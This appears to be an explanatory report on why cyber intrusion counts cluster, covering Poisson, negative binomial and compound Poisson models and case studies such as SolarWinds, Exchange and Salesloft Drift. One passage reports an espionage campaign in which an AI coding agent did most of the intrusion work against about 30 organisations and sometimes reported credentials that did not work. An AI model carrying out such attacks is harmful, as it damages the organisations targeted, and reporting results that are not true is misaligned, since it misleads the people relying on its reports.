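# Overdispersion and Campaign Clustering in Cyber Intrusion Counts

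## Independence, overdispersion and what a campaign is

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems. Insurers, regulators and security teams count intrusions to estimate how often they happen and how much next year's count might differ from this year's. Many intrusions are linked, because attackers who find a flaw in a widely used mail server, or slip malicious code into one supplier's software update, can reach thousands of organisations at once, as they did in the Exchange and SolarWinds campaigns. The simplest estimates treat intrusions as independent, but yearly counts of victims vary far more than they would if that were true. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and it makes past rates a weaker guide to the future. This clustering also raises the chance that one campaign reaches several firms with similar technology, including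 the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

### The Poisson process

The standard model of unrelated accidents is the Poisson process. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University define it by three assumptions: events arrive one at a time, the numbers of events in separate stretches of time are independent, and the average rate is constant. Their examples include cars entering a shopping centre at five a minute and raisins in cookie dough.

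The last assumption still allows the rate to change over time, provided that the forecaster knows how it will change. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the rate follows a path that the modeller sets in advance. The yearly count still follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the rate added up over the year.

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and a construction in *Basic Concepts of the Poisson Process* shows why. The year is divided into n short slices, each with a small probability p of containing one intrusion and otherwise containing none. The mean number of intrusions is np. The count in each slice has variance p(1 − p), and because the slices are independent, these variances add up to np(1 − p). As the slices get shorter with np held at a fixed value λ, p approaches zero and the variance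 approaches λ, which is also the mean. With a mean of ten intrusions a year, the variance is 9.73 for one-day slices and 9.9998 for one-minute slices.

If intrusion counts follow a Poisson distribution, a forecaster who knows that the mean is 10 a year also knows that the standard deviation is the square root of 10, about 3.2, and that roughly 96% of years will bring between 4 and 16 intrusions. If they don't, that range is wrong even when the mean is right.

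### Measuring overdispersion

A count is overdispersed when its variance exceeds its mean. The dispersion index is the variance divided by the mean, so a Poisson count has an index of 1. The invented figures below give eight years of victim counts (organisations compromised per year) for two sectors. For sector B, they also give the number of campaigns behind the victims.

| Year | Victims, sector A | Victims, sector B | Campaigns, sector B |
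|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 25 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Variance | 9.7 | 127.4 | 4.0 |
| Dispersion index | 0.97 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

The index for sector B's victims is the variance of the yearly counts divided by their mean, which is 10. The counts differ from the mean by −6, −7, 21, −5, −8, −4, 15 and −6, and the squares of these differences add up to 892. Dividing 892 by 7, one less than the number of years because the mean comes from the same data, gives a variance of 127.4 and an index of 12.7.

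Eight years is a short record, so the index can vary widely by chance. For a true Poisson process, it falls between about 0.24 and 2.3 in 95% of such records. Sector A is well inside that range, even though its count rose from 6 to 15 in two years, which could be mistaken for a trend. Sector B's victim count is far outside the range, although its campaign count looks consistent with a Poisson process. Two campaigns, one in year 3 and one in year 7, hit 25 organisations each, and the other thirty hit one each.

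Overdispersion does not change the estimated average, but it widens the error around it. The University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Negative Binomial Regression Modeling* analyzes a 1990 survey that asked 1,308 Americans how many homicide victims they knew. Among both Black and white respondents, the variance was roughly double the mean. A Poisson model predicted that 94 of the 159 Black respondents would know no victim, but the actual number was 119. Using the negative binomial, a count distribution with an extra parameter for clustering, kept the estimated difference between the groups at 1.73 but raised its standard error from 0.15 to 0.24.

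The same thing happens to sector B. Under the Poisson assumption, eight years of counts with a mean of 10 give the yearly rate a 95% margin of error of about ±2.2. With the observed variance, the margin is about ±7.8. The margin grows with the square root of the dispersion index, so an index of 12.7 makes it about 3.6 times as wide.

### Victims, campaigns and disclosures

A campaign is a set of intrusions in which linked attackers use the same vulnerability, compromised supplier or tool. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, instead groups intrusion activity over a set period by common targets and objectives. Its campaigns include a month-long ransomware attack on a single network and an operation that entered at least six US state government networks. Campaign boundaries can also change later. Researchers first noticed that Operation Dream Job, which used fake job offers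 as bait, overlapped with the separately named Operation Interception. By 2022 they described Dream Job as an umbrella term that covered Interception, so anyone who had counted them as two campaigns would have had to count them as one.

Counting victims is also difficult because someone must decide how far an attacker has to get before a target counts as a victim. The catalogue's SolarWinds entry gives about 18,000 affected customers, but the attackers went on to exploit far fewer of them.

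Most statistics count disclosures, the notices that organisations file when the law requires them to, rather than counting campaigns or victims directly. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) collected 8,019 filings from US state and federal agencies in 2025. One breach often triggers filings in several states, so the report groups related filings together, which gives 4,080 distinct breaches. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,321. All three figures are defensible counts for 2025, but the largest is more than twice the smallest, and none of them groups breaches by campaign.

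Disclosures also arrive late. Change Healthcare, which processes US medical claims, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024 and sent its final notification in October 2025. The 192.7 million people affected make up more than half of Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's total for 2025.

The best public figures for comparing events with victims cover supply chain attacks, in which intruders breach a vendor that holds other organisations' data. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025) counts only the breached vendor as an event and lists the other affected organisations separately. The table combines that report's yearly series with half-year figures from the Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) and from the 2026 release.

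| Period | Supply chain attacks | Organisations affected | Organisations per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69 | 687 | 10.0 |
| 2021 | 84 | 558 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 115 | 1,748 | 15.2 |
| 2023 | 242 | 2,768 | 11.4 |
| 2024 | 134 | 657 | 4.9 |
| First half of 2025 | 79 | 690 | 8.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 38 | 206 | 5.4 |

The two counts can move in opposite directions. Between 2022 and 2024, attacks rose by 17% while the number of organisations affected fell by 62%. The HIPAA Journal's *U.S. Data Compromises Hit Record Breaches in 2025* reports that in 2025 the number of attacks rose by one while the number of organisations affected nearly doubled, from 660 to 1,251.

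Over the five full years in the table, the dispersion index is about 36 for attacks and about 720 for organisations affected. Five data points are weak evidence, but a gap like this would be expected if a few vendors account for a large share of the victims. The attack counts are also far from Poisson. Either the underlying attack rate changed over the period or single campaigns breached several vendors, and these totals are not enough to tell which.

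They are also incomplete. The 2024 figure omits the organisations that depended on Change Healthcare, because its parent company had not disclosed how many there were. Only 35% of breach notices in 2024, and 24% in the first half of 2026, described how the attackers got in, so the table omits an unknown number of supply chain attacks. Part of the recent fall may be due to this decline in disclosure.

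### Three sources of clustering

Each of the three Poisson assumptions can fail, and each failure produces clustering of a different kind.

Suppose first that the rate varies and is not known in advance. Broken wrists cluster on icy days although no fall causes another, and a hospital that cannot foresee the weather sees its counts swing. In computer security, a new tool might have the same effect as ice. The Identity Theft Resource Center connects the jump in breaches in 2023 to cheap breach kits that became widely available in criminal marketplaces. If half of all years have a rate of 5 and half a rate of 15, the mean count is 10. The variance is 35, which is the Poisson variance of 10 plus the rate's own variance of 25, so the index of dispersion is 3.5.

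Rates also differ between firms, for instance between those that require two-factor authentication and those that accept a password alone. Such fixed differences make some firms repeat victims, but they do not make the sector's yearly total overdispersed, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is Poisson even when their rates differ. Where rates vary, a bad quarter is a reason to expect another while the cause lasts, and the remedy is for the weaker firms to improve their controls.

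Events may also arrive in bulk, as when a coach crash sends forty people to hospital together. In cyber intrusions, a poisoned software update or a flaw in a product that many firms use can cause this kind of clustering. Böhme, Laube and Riek point out in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* that such flaws put many firms at risk of loss at the same time and so make very large combined losses more likely. The standard fix, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* mentions in passing, is to treat each batch as a single arrival and attach a number to it. When the arrivals are campaigns and the numbers are their victim counts, this becomes the compound Poisson model.

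When intrusions share a cause, both the forecast and the defence change. Once firms have fixed the vulnerability, forty victims last month are little reason to expect forty more. The forecast depends on how often large campaigns occur and how large they get, which is hard to estimate because a decade may pass without one. A firm with excellent passwords is still exposed through a software update it trusts, so it gains more from limiting what its suppliers' software can access, or from not relying on the same supplier as everyone else.

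With contagion, events are not independent, because one event makes others more likely. Examples include influenza in an office, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next), and a thief who uses one company's email account to deceive its customers. An intrusion today raises the risk over the coming days, so it matters most to act quickly by isolating machines, changing stolen passwords and telling business partners. Early cyber models used Poisson processes. Later modellers, as *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) recounts, turned to Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones, and to models borrowed from epidemiology.

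Researchers in this field use "systemic" in different ways. Awiszus and colleagues call independent risks "idiosyncratic", risks from common vulnerabilities "systematic" and risks from contagion "systemic", and they class supplier attacks as systemic. Böhme and colleagues use "systemic" for vulnerabilities that many firms share. A vendor breach that exposes all the vendor's customers at once is a shared cause in the sense used above, whatever an insurer calls it.

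The sources are difficult to distinguish using yearly totals, and the best evidence of this comes from finance, where bankruptcies also cluster. *Model risk on credit risk* (2015) lists shared economic conditions, contagion between linked companies, and what it calls the "Enron effect", in which news about one company changes the assessed risk of others with no link to it. In *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, Mori (2026) tried to separate contagion from the effects of a fluctuating environment using 104 years of corporate defaults recorded by the rating agency Moody's.

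On its own, a model with a changing environment and no contagion fitted the default counts better than either of two contagion models. Mori then added contagion to the changing-environment model. A cumulative form, in which every default adds to the danger for the survivors, improved the fit substantially for risky borrowers and for all borrowers together, with weaker evidence for safe ones. The changing environment already accounted for most of the apparent effect of a second form, in which one infectious default raises the danger and later ones add nothing. Even a century of data gave only a partial answer, which depended on the kind of contagion assumed. The Identity Theft Resource Center's series begins in 2005, so explaining why intrusions cluster requires more than totals. It also requires the histories of particular campaigns, the exact timing of events, or records of which firms were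 breached together.

### Two practical questions

For sector B, the Poisson formula gave the estimated intrusion rate a margin of error of 2.2 a year, but the realistic margin was 7.8. An insurer or security team that used the smaller figure would be far too confident in the estimate.

The other is how likely attackers are to compromise several firms in the same period, and the average rate can be almost useless for estimating this. Take five firms that each face a 5% chance of compromise in a year. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that two or more firms are compromised is about 2.3%, and the chance that all five are is about 3 in 10 million. If every intrusion instead comes through a supplier that all five share and reaches all of them, both chances are 5%. The expected number of victims is 0.25 per year in either case. Real firms are somewhere between these extremes, and their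 position is measured by the intrusion correlation, which is the correlation between two firms' yes-or-no outcomes in the same period.

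## Case records of campaigns that hit many organisations

The best investigative accounts of individual campaigns give both how many organisations the attackers could have entered and how many they did enter. The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 and the Exchange campaign of 2021 are the most thoroughly documented. Both began with software that thousands of organisations used, but the attackers exploited their access in very different ways.

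### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages computer networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service breached the company's own network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. Nobody has established how the attackers first got in. SolarWinds thinks they most likely exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee.

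The attackers had access to SolarWinds' development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into its Orion product. The versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020 carried a working back door, a hidden way into the networks of customers who installed them. The attackers' tool added the back door while SolarWinds' automated system was assembling the finished program, without changing the source code, so customers received it in a genuine update.

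The US government learned of the SolarWinds campaign in early December 2020. In *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, his Senate testimony as acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Wales (2021) called the nearly 18,000 organisations that received the malicious version of the company's software "exposed". He called only a much smaller number "compromised", those where the attackers had used the back door and moved further into the network. By March 2021 CISA had confirmed that nine federal agencies and a number of private organisations, mostly in the IT sector, had been compromised.

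SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the back door. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, and others installed it on a server without internet access, so the back door could not contact the attackers. The attackers seem to have ignored nearly all of the customers whose servers did connect. The estimate comes from a sample of DNS records, which log the internet addresses that computers look up. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, though it says the figure is consistent with estimates from the US government and outside researchers.

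A database could therefore record this campaign as 18,000 victims or as fewer than 100, which is under 0.6% of the larger count. The larger count is a better guide to the cost of the response, because every organisation with the malicious version had to find out whether anyone had used it. The smaller one is better for estimating how many organisations had information stolen.

The gap also affects the chance that two particular firms are compromised together. If the attackers had picked 100 of the 18,000 customers at random, they would have had about a 3 in 100,000 chance of picking both firms. But they were after particular kinds of organisation, so the chance is higher for two firms that interest the same intelligence service. We can't tell how much higher from the public record, because nobody has published a list of the customers the attackers passed over.

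The attackers also got in by routes other than Orion. SecurityWeek reported Wales's estimate that roughly 30% of the victims CISA had identified had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Wales testified that the attackers had broken into some organisations' Microsoft Office 365 accounts before the back door shipped, by a route that investigators had not identified. A firm that did not use Orion could therefore still be a target of the same campaign.

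### Exchange

In early 2021 attackers exploited four flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email server software. The flaws affected the version that organisations run on their own machines, but not the cloud version. Together, they let an intruder who didn't know a password take over any Exchange server reachable over the internet, according to *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), an analysis by the Slovak security company ESET.

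The first known attacks date from 3 January 2021, two days before a security researcher reported the flaws to Microsoft. Microsoft attributed them to a group it calls Hafnium, which the US government has since linked to China's Ministry of State Security. On 27 February, Microsoft told DevCore, the firm that had reported the flaws, that patches were almost ready. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, security researchers noticed a rise in suspicious activity on Exchange servers the same day. Several more groups began attacking over the next two days.

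Microsoft released the patches on 2 March, 58 days after the first known attack. The table shows when other attackers appeared. The dates up to 5 March come from ESET, and the last row comes from Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021).

| First seen, 2021 | Attackers | Known targets |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Tick | An IT services company in East Asia |
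| 1 March | LuckyMouse | A government body in the Middle East |
| 1 March | Calypso | Government bodies in the Middle East and South America, then others |
| 1 March | Websiic | Seven email servers in Asia and Eastern Europe |
| 2 March, hours before the patch | Winnti Group | Two companies in East Asia |
| 3 March | Tonto Team | Two companies in Eastern Europe |
| 3 March | Unidentified users of the ShadowPad back door | Two companies, in East Asia and the Middle East |
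| 3 March | "Opera" cluster | About 650 servers in three days |
| 4 March | Mikroceen | A utility in Central Asia |
| 5 March | DLTMiner | Several servers that others had already attacked |
| Mostly 18–20 March | Pydomer ransomware | About 1,500 systems |

ESET could only observe servers that ran its own products, so any of these groups may have started earlier elsewhere. Five of the ten groups it identified attacked before the patch existed, so they cannot have learned of the flaws by studying it. Either they found the flaws independently within a few weeks of one another, which would be a remarkable coincidence, or someone shared the information. ESET could not establish how the exploit had spread.

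Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) put the number of Exchange servers at nearly 400,000 on 1 March. Just over 100,000 were still vulnerable on 9 March, and about 82,000 a few days later. By 25 March organisations had patched or otherwise protected more than 92% of the known servers.

Installing the patch did not remove web shells, small scripts that intruders had already left so that they could return and run commands. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for compromised machines, found web shells at 34,647 internet addresses in the last week of March (*Exchange Scanning #5*, 2021). That number equals about 9% of the servers online on 1 March, although one address can host several servers. Shadowserver also found 253,839 distinct web shell links, about seven per address. Some links may lead to the same script, but Microsoft also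 found several web shells on many of the unpatched servers it examined, and ESET sometimes found several groups targeting the same organisation.

The best victim count for a single attacker came in July 2025, when the US Justice Department announced the arrest in Italy of an alleged Hafnium hacker. An FBI official said then that the group had targeted more than 60,000 US organisations and compromised more than 12,700 of them. The department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, from April 2026, repeats the second figure. Together the figures imply a success rate of about 21%, far above the SolarWinds attackers' 0.6%. The two rates measure different things, because Hafnium chose its 60,000 targets while most SolarWinds customers were merely available. The Justice Department still calls Hafnium's campaign "indiscriminate", which fits the numbers.

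### Shared cause and contagion in the same case

Most of the Exchange victims were compromised through a set of flaws in the same product, but some intrusions led directly to others. The operators of Lemon Duck, a cryptocurrency-mining botnet, used compromised mail servers to send infected emails from their victims' own mailboxes. DLTMiner may have entered through web shells that earlier intruders had left behind. Other attackers collected passwords that could get them back into a network long after its owner had patched the server.

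On one server, Lemon Duck's operators removed another group's web shell and then closed one of the flaws to keep others out. Their intrusion made the next one less likely, which is the reverse of contagion.

The spread of the exploit between groups is harder to classify. Microsoft saw numerous attackers adopt it in the three weeks after the patch, some by adapting published demonstration code. If publication prompted these attackers, the surge would have followed however many organisations Hafnium had entered. Publication was already coming, because DevCore had reported the flaws in January. So a shared cause probably explains more of the March surge than contagion does, at least for the groups that arrived after the patch. It is unclear how the groups that arrived just before the patch got the exploit. They would be another case of shared cause if it leaked, and of contagion only if they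 learned it from earlier intrusions.

There were a few intrusions in January and February, then a burst that faded as organisations patched. Contagion produces the same pattern, so determining whether it was the cause requires not only the dates of the intrusions but also the date of the patch and some knowledge of who had the exploit.

### Campaigns since 2025

Attackers can also reach many firms without exploiting a flaw in any of their systems. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where firms keep records of their own clients. It connects using tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers had stolen these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy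 data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's researchers said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

The victims included Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, all of which sell security products. Okta, which sells login services, also used Drift, and the attackers tried to use its token, stolen from Salesloft. They failed because Okta accepted connections with that token only from approved internet addresses. If enough firms take such precautions, a breach at a shared supplier produces a smaller cluster of intrusions than the supplier's customer list would suggest.

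The Drift attackers also searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud access keys, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. These credentials could give access to the systems of a company that had never used Drift. A shared cause at one supplier could therefore lead to contagion among its customers' customers, though nobody has published a count of such follow-on intrusions.

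In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. As with Exchange, the flaws were in the version that organisations run themselves, and several attackers used them within weeks. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group that deployed ransomware. Eye Security, a Dutch company that scanned the internet for affected servers, found more than 400 compromised systems.

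*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that used the company's Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into only a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

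This campaign had few victims, but it is relevant because a shortage of labour may be one reason the SolarWinds attackers exploited so few of the networks they could enter. Skilled people need days or weeks to move through a network by hand, and no intelligence service has enough of them for 18,000 networks. If AI agents do that work, the number of organisations exploited could move closer to the number exposed. The 2025 campaign is only weak evidence for this. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, which slowed the attackers, but AI models have improved a lot since then. In 2026 attackers compromised widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack, which gave them a route to several AI developers.

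| Campaign | Exposed or targeted | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, through Orion | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 |
| Exchange, all attackers | Nearly 400,000 servers | Web shells at 34,647 addresses in late March 2021 |
| Exchange, Hafnium in the US | More than 60,000 organisations | More than 12,700 |
| Salesloft Drift | More than 700 organisations | No reliable total |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Roughly 30 organisations | A small number |

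### How large clusters are

A handful of famous cases cannot show how big a typical campaign is, so the main source on typical size is a series by the Cyentia Institute, a US research firm, and RiskRecon, a Mastercard company that rates suppliers' security. They collect incidents in which trouble at one central firm causes losses at others.

The Cyentia Institute's *2019 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* covers 813 incidents with 5,437 downstream losses, a mean of 6.7 per incident. The 2021 report covers 897 incidents, each involving at least three firms. The 2025 report covers more than 1,500 incidents from 2008 to 2024 and more than 12,000 downstream firms, or about eight per incident. Black Kite, which also rates suppliers' security, counted 136 incidents and 719 named downstream firms in its 2026 report, a mean of 5.3. These averages fall within the range of 5 to 15 organisations per supply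 chain attack in the Identity Theft Resource Center's series.

All of these collections depend largely on public disclosures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The averages also hide the variation between incidents, which matters more. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS Tsunami* (2021) gives a fuller distribution for 50 extreme incidents.

| Collection | Incidents | Downstream firms | Mean | Median | Largest |
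|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia and RiskRecon, 2019 | 813 | 5,437 losses | 6.7 | – | – |
| Cyentia and RiskRecon, 2021 | 897 | – | – | – | 550 |
| Cyentia, 50 extreme incidents, 2021 | 50 | 3,495 | 70 | 31 | 800 |
| Cyentia and RiskRecon, 2025 | Over 1,500 | Over 12,000 | About 8 | – | – |
| Black Kite, 2026 | 136 | 719 named | 5.3 | – | – |

Among the 50 extreme incidents, the median number of downstream firms was 31, but the mean was about 70. A quarter of the incidents involved three or four firms, and another quarter involved 55 or more. The largest, the 2021 ransomware attack through Kaseya, hit 800 firms. IT service companies use Kaseya's software to manage their clients' computers. The next two largest incidents involved Global Payments, a card payment processor (678 firms), and Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities (352 firms).

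These three incidents account for 52% of all the downstream firms. Without them, the mean falls from 70 to about 35, close to the median. A forecaster whose records omitted them would expect half as many victims from each extreme campaign and could not detect the mistake from the other 47 incidents.

Correcting one incident can have a similar effect. After Cyentia finished its analysis, an update to the underlying database raised Blackbaud's count from 352 to more than 800. That change alone raises the mean to about 79 but leaves the median at 31. The 2021 edition of Cyentia's series with RiskRecon gives Blackbaud's count as 550.

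The skew is greater still across all incidents. The 897 multi-party incidents in the 2021 edition come from a database of more than 103,000 events, so fewer than 1% of recorded events reached three or more firms. The 50 extreme incidents affected about 3,500 downstream firms, compared with 5,437 downstream losses in all 813 incidents of the 2019 edition. The comparison is rough because the two collections cover different years, but it suggests that a few percent of multi-party incidents could account for around half of the victims. The compound Poisson model therefore needs the whole distribution of cluster sizes, not just an average.

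The same firms also turn up repeatedly. In the 2019 edition, 512 firms were at the centre of the 813 incidents, and the 5,437 losses fell on 4,180 firms. In the 2025 edition, companies with revenue above $10 billion were at the centre of an incident or downstream of one about twice as often as their numbers would suggest. Large companies have more suppliers and customers, which may explain this, but journalists and regulators also watch them more closely.

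### Intrusions that the collections miss, and losses that were not intrusions

Cyentia counts firms that suffered losses, many of which never had an intruder in their own systems. In 19 of the 50 extreme incidents, attackers stole data that other firms had entrusted to the central firm. Those other firms had to notify their customers and deal with the consequences, even though nobody had entered their networks. Others suffered fraud, lawsuits or service outages.

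Attackers could get inside a downstream firm's own systems mainly through compromised software or dependencies, and through systems that the firms shared. These two kinds of incident account for about 47% of the downstream firms. The clusters in this collection are therefore too large on average, perhaps by a factor of two, to estimate how often intruders enter several companies at once.

Cyentia's selection of the 50 incidents also inflates the typical size. Cyentia listed the largest incidents by financial loss, number of records and number of firms, then favoured those with good public information. The median for all multi-party incidents must be far lower than the 31 in this unusual group, because the mean for all such incidents is only about seven or eight. Every collection also omits campaigns that stayed secret or that hit a few small firms that never reported them.

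Other biases make the clusters too small. Where a company reported a range of affected firms, Cyentia used the lower end. Black Kite's count of 719 covers only firms that someone has named. Disclosure is also slow. In Cyentia's data, half of the downstream firms become involved within 151 days of the initial event, and three quarters within 379 days. A count made five months after a breach would therefore miss about half of the firms that eventually appear, and any collection will undercount its latest year. The 2019 and 2021 editions also give the 379-day figure, so Cyentia may have reused a single estimate rather than calculated it three times.

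The largest omission is campaigns with no central firm. Hafnium broke into each Exchange server separately, so there was no supplier whose breach notice would link the victims. It had 12,700 US victims, about 16 times the 800 in the largest cluster among Cyentia's 50 extreme incidents, so 800 is too low a worst case for a forecast.

Attribution is also a problem, because security companies give the same attackers different names. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers*, a reposted news story, describes three clusters of attackers that FireEye had tracked since January 2021. Nobody could tell whether they overlapped with the groups ESET had found. ESET's ten groups are probably all distinct from Hafnium, according to slides from the security conference Botconf (2022).

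If a campaign has to be the work of linked attackers, the Exchange attacks were therefore at least eleven campaigns. Ten of the attackers have a usable victim count. Hafnium had 12,700 victims, Pydomer 1,500, the "Opera" cluster 650, Websiic seven, and six others one or two each. The median is 2 and the mean is about 1,490. These figures are only illustrative, because they mix organisations with servers, include some servers that attackers may only have targeted, and cover only what each observer could detect. Grouping the intrusions by vulnerability would instead give one cluster of nearly 15,000, minus any double-counting of organisations that several groups had entered.

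Grouping intrusions by vulnerability is safer for forecasting the yearly number of victims. The ten sets of intrusions fell within three months because they depended on the same flaws, and a model that treated them as independent campaigns would greatly underestimate the probability of a year like 2021. The attackers' identities matter more for predicting which firms will be compromised together. Tick and LuckyMouse used the same exploit one day apart, but the first victims ESET found were an IT company in East Asia for Tick and a government body in the Middle East for LuckyMouse.

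## Probability theory of the negative binomial and compound Poisson models

In a hypothetical sector, attackers compromise an average of 12 organisations a year, and the variance of the yearly count is 120. The dispersion index is therefore 10. A Poisson distribution with the same mean has a variance of only 12, so it cannot describe these counts. The extra variance could come from a rate that changes from year to year, or from campaigns that each produce a batch of victims. These two mechanisms can produce exactly the same distribution of yearly totals.

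### A rate that varies

The first approach comes from a study of accidents in British munitions factories. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether some workers were especially prone to accidents or merely unlucky. If every worker faced the same risk, the number of accidents per worker should follow a Poisson distribution. The table shows their accident counts over five weeks for nearly 650 women who made six-inch high-explosive shells.

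| Accidents | Women observed | Poisson | Varying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

More women had no accident, and more had three or more, than a Poisson distribution with a single rate predicts. Greenwood and Yule therefore supposed that each woman's accidents followed a Poisson distribution with her own rate, θ. They first tried a normal distribution for the rates, but it allows negative values, so they settled on the gamma distribution, which is skewed and starts at zero. With mean m and shape k, its variance is m²/k and its density f(θ) is proportional to θᵏ⁻¹ exp(−kθ/m).

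To find the probability of n accidents, multiply the Poisson probability of n at each rate by the density of that rate, then add up over all rates:

P(n) = ∫ [exp(−θ) θⁿ / n!] f(θ) dθ

The product inside the integral is proportional to θⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−(1 + k/m)θ), which has the form of another gamma density, so the integral has a known value. The result is the negative binomial distribution:

P(n) = [Γ(n + k) / (Γ(k) n!)] (1 − p)ᵏ pⁿ, where p = m/(m + k)

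Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The variance of the count is m + m²/k. The first term is the average Poisson variance, because the variance at any fixed rate equals that rate and the rates average m. The second term is the variance of the rates themselves.

In the invented sector, the mean m is 12 and the total variance is 120, so variation in the rate must contribute the remaining 108. This gives k = 144/108 = 4/3 and p = 0.9. The chance of a year with no victims is (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.1^(4/3), or 4.6%. If intrusions were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 12 a year, that chance would be about 6 in a million.

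This k implies very large swings in the underlying rate, which would be below 3 in about one year in six and above 24 in about one year in eight. A forecaster who finds such swings implausible has a reason to doubt that varying rates alone explain the overdispersion.

In Greenwood and Yule's model, the rate varies between people, but for a sector's yearly total the relevant variation is between years. The algebra is the same, but a k estimated from how often firms are repeat victims does not measure how much the rate varies from year to year.

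Nothing about accidents requires the rates to follow a gamma distribution. Greenwood and Yule wrote that "considerations of practical convenience" had dictated the choice, and that any number of other skewed curves would meet the requirements. Their model fit reasonably well. If it were true, a fit at least as bad would occur 29%, 64% and 18% of the time in the three groups of workers they tabulated.

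### Campaigns that bring several victims

In the compound Poisson model, campaigns arrive as a Poisson process at rate λ per year, and each adds a random number of victims, the cluster size X. The model assumes that cluster sizes are independent of one another and of the number of campaigns. In the example, λ is 3, the average size E[X] is 4 and the average squared size E[X²] is 40. These averages would result, for instance, if eight out of every eleven campaigns hit a single firm and the other three hit twelve firms each.

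A year with N campaigns has an expected victim count of N × E[X]. Since N averages λ, the mean count is λE[X], which is 3 × 4 = 12.

The count varies partly because campaigns differ in size. The variance of X is E[X²] − E[X]² = 40 − 16 = 24. N campaigns contribute N times that, or 3 × 24 = 72 on average. The number of campaigns also varies, with variance λ, and each extra campaign raises the expected count by E[X]. This adds λE[X]² = 3 × 16 = 48. The sum is

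λ(E[X²] − E[X]²) + λE[X]² = λE[X²] = 120

Dividing the variance by the mean gives a dispersion index of E[X²]/E[X] = 10. The campaign rate cancels, so a sector with twice as many campaigns of the same kind would have the same index.

The index is also the average size of the campaign that a randomly chosen victim belongs to. Eleven typical campaigns include eight with one victim each and three with twelve each, so the average campaign size is 4. Averaged over the 44 victims instead, the campaign size is 10. An insurer that asked its clients how many other firms were hit in the same campaign would therefore get a much larger figure than the average campaign size.

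A year has no victims only if it has no campaigns, which happens about once in 20 years (probability e⁻³, or 5.0%). If the 12 intrusions expected each year were independent, a year without victims would occur about once in 160,000 years.

### The same distribution from both models

For one particular set of cluster sizes, the compound Poisson count is exactly negative binomial. The sizes must follow the logarithmic distribution, in which a campaign has x victims with probability

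P(X = x) = pˣ / [x × −ln(1 − p)], for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The shortest proof uses generating functions. The generating function of a count is the sum P(0) + P(1)s + P(2)s² + …, in which each probability appears as a coefficient, so two counts with the same generating function have the same distribution. It also turns addition into multiplication: if G(s) is the generating function of one campaign's size, the total from N independent campaigns has G(s) to the power N. Averaging that over a Poisson number of campaigns gives

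exp(λ[G(s) − 1])

For logarithmic sizes, G(s) = ln(1 − ps)/ln(1 − p). Now set the campaign rate λ to −k ln(1 − p). The exponent becomes k ln(1 − p) − k ln(1 − ps), so the whole expression is

[(1 − p)/(1 − ps)]ᵏ

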